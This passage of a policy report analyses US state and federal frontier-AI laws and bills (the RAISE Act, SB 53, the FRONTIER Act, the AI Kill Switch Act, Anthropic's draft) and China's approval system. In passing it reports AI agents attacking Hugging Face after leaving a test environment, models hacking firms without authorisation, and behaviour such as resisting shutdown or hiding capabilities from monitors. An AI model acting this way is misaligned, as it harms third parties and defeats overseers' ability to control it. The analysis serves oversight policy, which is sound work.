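In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with language copied almost word for word from SB 53. She signed the original bill on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she called the changes "certain clarifications". The final text, published by the New York State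 Senate, differs from the original bill on most of the points that matter here.

| | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Models posing an unreasonable risk | Deployment banned | No ban |
| Court order against a developer | Attorney general may seek an injunction | No such provision |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
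| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some events that only raise the risk of harm | Within 72 hours, mostly after someone is hurt |

Lapowsky points out in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that under the new wording, a company could release a model that had failed its own safety tests. The law would not prohibit this, though the company's published framework might.

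Hochul proposed the change after AI companies and start-ups had urged her to bring the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reports that the trade group NetChoice had lobbied against the bill. In the week of Hochul's proposal, a political action committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly.

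Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Bores blamed pressure from big technology companies. Hochul's office said that donations had no influence on her decisions. Bores held a fundraiser for her that brought in $250,000, and The American Prospect reports that Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, held another. None of these accounts names a company that asked specifically to remove the ban, but Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) says the industry opposed the deleted provisions.

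The best argument for Hochul's version is that it matches California's rules. Tech:NYC (2025), a group representing New York's technology companies, welcomed the law because this reduces the "patchwork" facing companies that operate in many states. The ban was also vague. The bill did not define an unreasonable risk and gave New York no testing body to help a court recognise one. Those flaws were good reasons to write a clearer standard, but Hochul's version removed the ban altogether.

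From January 2027, New York's final law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the new office in the Department of Financial Services that receives it does not decide whether a model is safe. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements, so New York could later ask for more information without a new statute.

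### Audits in Illinois and California

SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, and an early draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Neither requirement became law. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says Hochul's amendments also removed an audit requirement, but the bill New York's legislature passed did not contain one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the requirement was in the bill as first introduced.

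Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law otherwise resembles California's and New York's. Starting in 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

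Cooley (2026) sees the law as a move from asking companies to describe their safety work to making them prove they do it. That should help with a weakness of SB 53, which gives the state little way to know whether a company follows its published framework. But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor checks a company against its own standards. A developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The White House Accord promises outside auditors a year sooner, but a company that ignores the accord faces no fine.

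California took up audits again on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which independent verification organisations assess AI models under the direction of a state agency, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. In an analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls these organisations "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model exceeds the legal minimum. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports.

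The registry could make it harder for a company to pass off a friendly consultant's report as an independent audit. Careful developers might also benefit from SB 813 if customers or insurers come to prefer verified models. But the system is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

### Whether disclosure and fines can delay a release

These laws give a developer some reason to delay a dangerous release. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that finds a severe danger shortly before launch must disclose it in its risk summary, break the law, or postpone the release while it fixes the problem. Few companies would want to announce a product and a serious unsolved danger in it on the same day, so many would probably postpone. But the law lets companies redact information for security reasons, and a company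 may honestly judge a risk acceptable when outsiders would not.

California can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework, for example by releasing a model more dangerous than the framework allows. But the developer can avoid a fine by changing the framework. Anthropic, for instance, dropped the pledge to pause from its scaling policy. SB 53 requires a company to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but doesn't stop the company from lowering its standards.

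The fines are too small to change many decisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest these duties cover, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. For the largest developers, it is far less. The $30 million penalty that New York's legislature passed would have equalled about three weeks' revenue for the same $500 million company. Several violations could add up to more, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing, but a company competing closely with rivals could treat the fine as a cost of launching.

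Annual audits are too infrequent to catch a particular release. At the pace of OpenAI's last two Astra releases, a company could launch four or five models between audits.

Employees may give the earliest warning, because they could report a danger weeks before a launch, while SB 53 doesn't require the company's own report until launch day. The law protects staff who handle critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public safety. New York's final law has no such protection. California's attorney general could pass the warning to federal officials, who could then decide whether to halt the release under export law, which they used against Fable.

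Disclosure laws can therefore delay a release if the developer cares about its reputation or isn't sure its model is safe, but not if the developer has decided to go ahead.

### Anthropic's letter to Newsom

In September 2026 Newsom convened a panel of AI experts to propose safety requirements. Anthropic sent him its recommendations on 15 October. According to CNA, the company recommended letting the government seek a court order to block any model that a review had found seriously risky.

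The proposal would restore something close to the injunction that New York gave up, and it answers some of Anthropic's complaints about the June export order. Officials would have to show a judge their evidence and the developer could reply, which is easier on developers than an order that takes effect at once. Anthropic had a commercial interest in predictable rules because it was about to sell shares to the public, but it was also asking for a power that a state could use against Anthropic's own models.

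To stop a dangerous release in court, California would need both a new right to sue and the developer's risk summary some weeks before release. A court can issue a temporary order within a day or so if the evidence is ready, but under SB 53 the state may not see the summary until the day of release. The state would also need experts, either its own or from a body such as CAISI, to test the developer's claims.

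In its letter, Anthropic also opposed requiring developers to build "kill switches" that could shut down an entire model if they lose control of it. It preferred narrower steps, such as disabling one misbehaving agent or cutting off one customer, which it said would be more effective. These steps would certainly do less damage than a complete shutdown like the one in June.

But a company can use narrow measures only if it knows which agents to stop. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had no customer to cut off because the agents were its own. A developer could try narrow measures first and use a full shutdown if they fail. Anthropic can evidently shut down models on its own servers, since it took two offline within hours in June. It had also cautiously supported SB 1047, which would have required a full-shutdown capability, though it may not have favored that requirement.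 Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether California adopts either idea.

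## US bills that would let officials or courts halt a model

Several members of Congress have proposed bills that would let a federal official or a judge stop a model, a power that California and New York left out of their laws. Companies could still release models without anyone's approval. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, argues that the June export order shows how urgently Congress needs to act.

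### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft covering topics from AI safety to teacher training. They later split it up, as Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe roughly as California's SB 53 does (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage). It defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this means the risk must already exist but the disaster need not be near, so a small chance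 of an enormous disaster might be enough for the secretary to act.

An order could cover a model's development, its release or its use inside the company. The secretary could limit the order to particular customers, uses or channels, or have it apply only while a stated safeguard is missing. The June order was much cruder because it had to be based on nationality.

The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary finds in writing that the danger is too imminent. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The company can ask for a hearing in the first ten days, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it.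 But the secretary can choose the hearing officer and makes the final decision.

To keep the model off the market for longer, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it repeatedly with a new finding each time. The secretary must lift an order once the company meets the conditions stated in it.

A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. Until the secretary issued a final order, no court could review a provisional one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models for 18 days in June, and GPT-5.6's limited preview lasted 13 days. Under this bill, both halts could have ended before a judge could consider them. If the secretary let a provisional order expire, a court might never rule on whether it was justified.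 Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days, but the secretary would have to publish final orders and not provisional ones.

The bill would also be the only way for anyone in the federal government, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other attempt. But this protection depends on the officials' reasons. A secretary who cited foreign military intelligence, as Lutnick partly did in June, could argue that export law still applied. The company would have to persuade a court that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason.

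The bill would give officials more information than they get now. Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed outside evaluator, which would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would also have to report serious incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). These include any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify. It probably wouldn't qualify under California law.

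A company that defied an order could face a fine of $10 million a day for each violation, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in about $14 million a day, so it could hardly treat the fine as a routine cost of launching a model.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), cites a Politico report from November that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte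 had not agreed to the changes. None of the reported changes concerns the emergency orders.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", as Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports.

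The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give this authority to the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The secretary could act only after determining that a "covered incident" had happened. Covered incidents would include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. They would also include some behaviour that hurts nobody, such as resisting a shutdown, hiding a capability from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

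The provision on unintended goals is very broad. A coding agent that deleted files without being asked might qualify, and the main limit on the secretary would be a requirement to respond proportionately. But a model that could help a terrorist build a weapon would not qualify until something had gone wrong. The bill is therefore much better suited to dealing with rogue agents than with dangerous models that people misuse.

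The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have claimed this exclusion in July, because its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Officials could have replied that the bill describes red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill covers only companies that sell access to the technology and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It isn't clear whether this definition covers a new model that no customer has used, although CISA could clarify it by rule.

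When writing its rules, CISA would have to consider responses such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. These would give the government some of the smaller sanctions needed for responsive regulation.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but the request would not suspend the order. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no date on which a halt must end. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

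Lieu argued in August that Congress should pass the bill by the end of the year because models were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November he was still planning to push for it (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

### The Senate negotiators' draft

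In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, have negotiated with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, over an AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Four days later they had published no text, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). The details below come mostly from unnamed aides and others close to the talks.

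The draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to test their models with government experts.

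Under a bill that covers only emergencies, officials have to show how dangerous a model is. A duty of care could be useful if it lets the secretary ask a company to prove it took precautions, because the company would then have to produce the evidence, and it usually has more than officials do. But such a general duty could leave a careful company unsure whether it had done enough, at least until regulators or courts worked out the details.

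### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

In June, Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments. It recommended that a government agency review companies' risk reports and outside evaluations, and it offered lawmakers a range of options for blocking dangerous models. Under the strictest option, the agency could bar a company from releasing more models if the company had skipped a required evaluation, denied the evaluator enough time or access, or deployed a model that an evaluation had found too dangerous. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already on sale.

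Anthropic also suggested ways to prevent abuse of this power. Lawmakers could make the agency ask a court for any remedy, or forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. They could also require it to treat models with the same capabilities alike, whoever built them.

By early November Anthropic was circulating a bill in Congress based on these ideas. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the private draft would let the government block a model only for a near-term danger about as large as the one in the FRONTIER Act, with over 50 people killed or badly hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could ask for a halt, and only a federal judge in Washington could order one.

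Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, every other federal agency and official would lose the power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

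The draft bill is weaker than the strictest option in the framework. As described, it wouldn't let the government stop a release just because a company had skipped its evaluation. It also leaves out the framework's fourth category of risk, AI that automates research and so speeds up the other dangers. Anthropic said the bill was consistent with the framework. That is fair insofar as the framework invited lawmakers to mix its options, but Anthropic chose fairly weak ones.

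### The four proposals compared

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | "The government"; details unsettled | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| What officials must show | Imminent catastrophic risk (more than 50 people or $1 billion) | That a covered incident has happened | That the model is unsafe; no published standard | Near-term risk of the same size, from three listed dangers |
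| Development and internal use | Both | Internal use probably, if the model is on sale; development unclear | Reports mention only release | Use, but development unclear |
| Length of a halt | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | No limit | Unknown | Unknown |
| Review | Hearing by the department; court only after a final order | Petition to the secretary; appeals court | Federal court | A judge decides before any halt |
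| State law | Overrides rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports; Trahan's revision would spare stricter ones | No general override | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides some rules on the same three subjects |

Suppose a company is big enough to be covered by all four bills and plans to release a new model in ten days. Its outside evaluator finds that anyone can get past the safeguards with a simple prompt and have the model guide them through making a dangerous virus. Nobody has been hurt, and the company keeps its release date because it thinks the evaluator is exaggerating.

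Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, which would leave a week to act. The secretary could give the company a few days to fix the safeguards and, if it refused, order it not to release the model until it fixed them. The company's staff could probably keep using the model, since an order could cover only the release.

Homeland Security could not use the AI Kill Switch Act yet, because no incident has happened. It would have to wait until somebody used the model to kill people, and even then the company might argue that the killer's conduct was not the model's.

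The Senate draft would apparently let officials block the release, but without a text nobody can tell whether they could do it within a week. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would get the same 72-hour warning and take the evaluator's report to a judge. If the company's experts left the judge unsure whether the danger was real, the release would probably go ahead.

The Kill Switch Act looks better in a different case. Suppose a model already on sale is doing routine work inside the company when its agents break into three small businesses and do $5 million in damage. The bill would let Homeland Security act at once, because the model has pursued a goal nobody gave it. Under the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, officials would have to show that the same model might soon do something hundreds of times worse. Congress could sensibly pass both House bills, using the FRONTIER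 Act for dangers officials can foresee and the Kill Switch Act for models that have already misbehaved.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Simple arithmetic shows how likely a disaster must be before a halt is worthwhile. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real model.

Let C be the cost of a halt to the company and its customers, H the harm the model might do, p the chance of that harm without a halt, and r the fraction by which the halt reduces that chance. The halt prevents an expected loss of p × r × H, so it is worth its cost when p is greater than C/(r × H). If a halt costs $200 million and halves the chance of a $1 billion harm, it is worth its cost when the chance of harm without it is above 40 per cent. For a $100 billion harm, the threshold is 0.4 per cent.

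| Possible harm | Break-even chance if the halt halves the risk | Break-even chance if it removes a tenth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 40% | Never pays |
| $10 billion | 4% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 0.4% | 2% |

The last column matters because a halt may remove little of the risk if a rival already sells an equally capable model or thieves have copied the weights. The June order would also remove little of the risk if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had shown.

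By this calculation, small halts are also easier to justify. If officials blocked only one capability for a week, at a cost of $20 million, and still halved the risk, the halt would break even at a 4 per cent chance of a $1 billion harm, down from 40 per cent. That is a good reason to let officials restrict part of a model, as both House bills do.

The sum leaves out a lot, including deaths and the benefits people would have gained from the model, for instance by using it to fix security flaws. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of a disaster is 0.4 per cent or 4 per cent. But the sum shows why "imminent" is an awkward requirement. For the largest disasters, a halt can be worthwhile even when the chance is far below what most people would call imminent. A judge who took the word in its everyday sense might refuse a halt that was well worth its cost.

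### Acting first or asking a judge

A better argument than speed for letting an official act alone is that the evidence may be too poor to persuade a judge. With good evidence, a judge can issue a temporary order about as quickly as Commerce acted in June. But a week of testing may produce a frightening result that experts interpret differently. If a judge is unpersuaded and the company publishes the weights, no one can recall them, whereas an official can lift a halt that proves mistaken. Officials may also have classified information about who wants the model that they can use at once but a court would need special arrangements to hear.

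Still, requiring a judge's approval would make officials write down their case before they do any damage. Anthropic says that in June it at first received only verbal evidence. The requirement would also make it harder to use the power to halt a model against a company the president dislikes, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that this danger is real. A developer may also share more test results if it knows a bad result will lead to a hearing rather than an immediate shutdown.

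The FRONTIER Act deals with some of this by requiring reasons, deadlines and a hearing. But 45 days is a long time to prevent judges from reviewing a halt. At the pace of OpenAI's last two Astra releases, a halt of that length could take up more than half the time before a successor replaced the model. A secretary who wanted to hurt a company could do so without ever having to defend the order in court.

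Anthropic's framework mentions a compromise, in which the agency could impose a temporary remedy in an emergency and a court would have to uphold it within a set period. Anthropic's draft bill, as described, doesn't include this. Congress could let the secretary stop a release for, say, seven days, unless a judge extended the halt. Officials could still act immediately, and the company would get a ruling while it still mattered. This seems better than either bill. Its main drawback is that a judge would have to decide a hard technical question in a week.

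### A threshold written by the regulated company

Critics object to the $1 billion and 50-person test partly because Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, included the test in its own draft. In a letter to senators in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government. They argued that technology companies cannot be trusted to write their own safety rules.

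State legislators used these numbers before Anthropic did, and the FRONTIER Act has nearly the same ones, so their appearance in Anthropic's draft is weak evidence that they are too high. A high threshold also keeps officials from halting a model over flaws that a software update could fix. Baker Botts observes that no incident disclosed so far has done $1 billion in damage or caused widespread deaths. Officials could still use the power, because they would need to show only that a model could do such harm.

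The better criticism of Anthropic's draft is that it would leave officials unable to halt models whose dangers fall below its threshold. If a model could help criminals shut down a chain of hospitals for a week, at a cost of $300 million, Commerce could not ask a judge for a halt, and no other agency could order one. The draft would also remove the doubtful claim to act that officials now have under export law. The same gap would exist for a model that helped people make chemical weapons, which California's definition covers but Anthropic's list of dangers apparently doesn't. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could still try to use other laws against lesser dangers.

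A threshold this high is reasonable for shutting down a whole model, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but much less so for narrow measures. Congress could keep the $1 billion threshold for a full halt and set a lower one, perhaps the Kill Switch Act's $100 million, for blocking one capability or one group of users.

### Federal preemption

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, has held up AI legislation for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a later attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

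Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop models. Representative Erin Houchin, a supporter, said a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the United States behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Unions and consumer groups objected that states had often protected people when Congress failed to. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

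The FRONTIER Act's limits on state law cover fewer subjects but have no expiry date. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. In exchange, the federal law would be tougher than most of the state laws it replaced, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. State attorneys general could receive the companies' reports and sue under the federal law.

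It would probably not stop a state from letting its attorney general ask a court to block a dangerous model, as Anthropic suggested to Newsom, because that isn't one of the three subjects. But a state requirement that developers get approval before release would probably conflict with the clause on outside audits, which also covers certification and approval.

A worse problem is that the bill's federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while its ban on state rules has no such minimum and protects developers of every size. Officials could raise the federal threshold but not lower it. If more efficient training methods produced a dangerous model below the threshold, its developer would have no federal duties under this law, and no state could require it to report an incident. Congress could easily fix this by letting officials lower the threshold or by limiting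 the ban to models that the federal duties cover.

Anthropic said in June that Congress should not override state laws unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. Quartz (2026) quotes the company as wanting to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". But the company's draft bill would override state rules in return for a power to halt models that is weaker than the framework's strictest option. Whether the bill meets the June condition depends on how strong the rest of it is.

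### The next Congress and the veto

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections. From January they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The new majority has some reason to act, since 56 per cent of respondents in an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. But some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees. That could slow a bill that falls under several committees' jurisdiction.

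Trahan will no longer need Obernolte to get a bill through the House. She could drop most of the preemption, which many Democrats dislike, and keep the emergency orders. But she would probably need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support the bill even if every Democrat did.

Trump could then veto it. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 votes in the House, where Democrats would be 31 short, and 67 in the Senate, where they would be 11 short. The FRONTIER Act had only 11 co-sponsors across both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, though many members vote for bills they haven't sponsored.

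It's hard to predict whether Trump would sign the FRONTIER Act. He has asked Congress for a law that overrides state AI rules (Reuters, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026), and the original bill would give him part of that. It would also give his commerce secretary a much firmer legal basis for halting a model than the June order had. But it would limit his freedom to improvise, and he has argued that new rules would slow American companies. Trahan's revision would override fewer state rules, which makes a veto more likely.

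The Democratic majorities make a strong bill easier to pass in the House, but it will probably need Trump's signature to become law before 2029. The most plausible bargain is some preemption of state law in return for a power to halt models, which is roughly what Obernolte and Trahan agreed on in July. Democrats could also attach a bill to defence or spending legislation that Trump wants to sign.

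## Systems that require approval before release

Licensing would make a developer wait for an official's approval before releasing a model, which the FRONTIER Act and the other emergency-order bills would not require. China already runs a system close to this for public chatbots, and two members of Congress proposed a much stricter one in September 2026.

### What changes when the developer has to wait

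Licensing makes the biggest difference when the evidence is unclear, as it was after Anthropic's laboratory trial of biological risk. An official trying to halt a model based on that trial might well have failed to persuade a judge. Under licensing, a regulator with the same results could have kept the model off the market until Anthropic ran a better trial or added safeguards.

Requiring approval also means that delay hurts the developer instead of the government. An official trying to halt a release fails if the release date arrives first, whereas a developer applying for a licence loses money every week the agency takes to decide. If the agency never answers, it has in effect refused the licence without giving reasons the developer could challenge.

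A milder rule requires developers to notify the government and then wait a fixed time. US merger law works roughly this way. Companies planning a large merger must usually wait 30 days, and officials who still object have to go to court. A waiting period gives officials time to find a danger, but the developer doesn't have to prove that its product is safe.

### China's security assessment and filing

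China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. A provider must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, reads that phrase broadly enough to include most public chatbots.

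Companies officially submit a "filing", but they generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. A company that builds an app on somebody else's approved model can usually complete a simpler registration with local officials.

TC260-003, a technical standard from February 2024, sets out the tests an applicant must run. The applicant writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and asks the model a sample of at least 1,000, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of the sample. The applicant also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. A model that refused everything would pass that test, so the applicant must also show that the model refuses no more than 5 per cent of another set of questions that it should answer, including some about Chinese politics and history.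 Officials can then question the model themselves.

Most of this concerns what a chatbot may say. The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. The other groups cover discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The standard also tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But these dangers are not among the 31 risks that the questions must cover, so a model could pass without anyone testing whether it can do these things.

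The Interim Measures set no deadline for a decision. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that a company in Hangzhou failed on its first attempt without learning exactly why, and that the process took months. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. It doesn't publish the number of rejected or abandoned applications, so outsiders can't tell how hard the test is to pass.

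A national standard replaced TC260-003 in November 2025 and kept its basic structure. An amended Cybersecurity Law followed on 1 January 2026 and includes the law's first article on AI. The article calls for better risk monitoring and safety supervision but doesn't add a test for dangerous capabilities to the filing process.

Some 400 services passed China's approval process in 2025 alone, which is good evidence that a country can require approval and still have a busy AI industry. The system provides little evidence that approval prevents catastrophes, because the tests mostly cover other things. The rules also apply to services, and publishing a model's weights may not count as providing one. China's most capable open-weight models may therefore reach the rest of the world without any official having tested their capabilities.

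### Warner's bills and the AI Safety Board

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models, according to Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner’s AI plan*. Developers would have to register each frontier model and give its weights to the NSA at least 21 days before putting it on the market, as PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* explains. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available. That minimum is about 7 per cent of daily revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, so it would hardly deter a large developer.

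The text published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) defines a frontier model as any model that performs well, or "could be modified" to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. This is wider than the hacking benchmark in Trump's executive order. Including models that could be modified is sensible because people often remove the safeguards from open-weight models. But many ordinary models might qualify after enough modification, so officials would have to decide how much modification to assume.

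If the NSA had a model's weights, it could test the model without relying on the developer to run it. But it would also hold copies of the most valuable property of every leading AI company, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. UK AISI has already had trouble containing the agents it tests. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon might also reasonably hesitate to give its weights to a Pentagon agency.

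Warner's September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would give a new AI Safety Board 45 days of access before release. On 29 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Cruz was himself negotiating a draft that reportedly would let the government block unsafe models, so he may have objected more to Warner's approach or timing than to giving the government power to halt releases. Warner promised to keep trying, but he would have to reintroduce the bill if it didn't pass before the new Congress in January.

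The bill would let the board examine a model for 45 days, but public descriptions don't establish that the board could also refuse its release. Without that power, the bill would create a waiting period rather than a licence requirement. The board could warn a developer on the last day, and the developer could still launch the next morning.

A waiting period could still be useful if Congress combined it with the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act. The board would find the danger before release, and the commerce secretary would have the power to act on it. Officials would also have evidence from their own tests, which should help an order survive a court challenge.

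### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill on 23 September 2026 that would set up a full approval system. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to decide what could be built afterwards.

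According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors had tightened the first definition since early September. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), included systems that merely "match" people across a "broad range" of tasks. Some people would say that models already on sale do that.

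The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. It would end when the new department was fully staffed and had written clear rules. After the pause, a developer would need the government's permission at several points:

1. The company needs a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.
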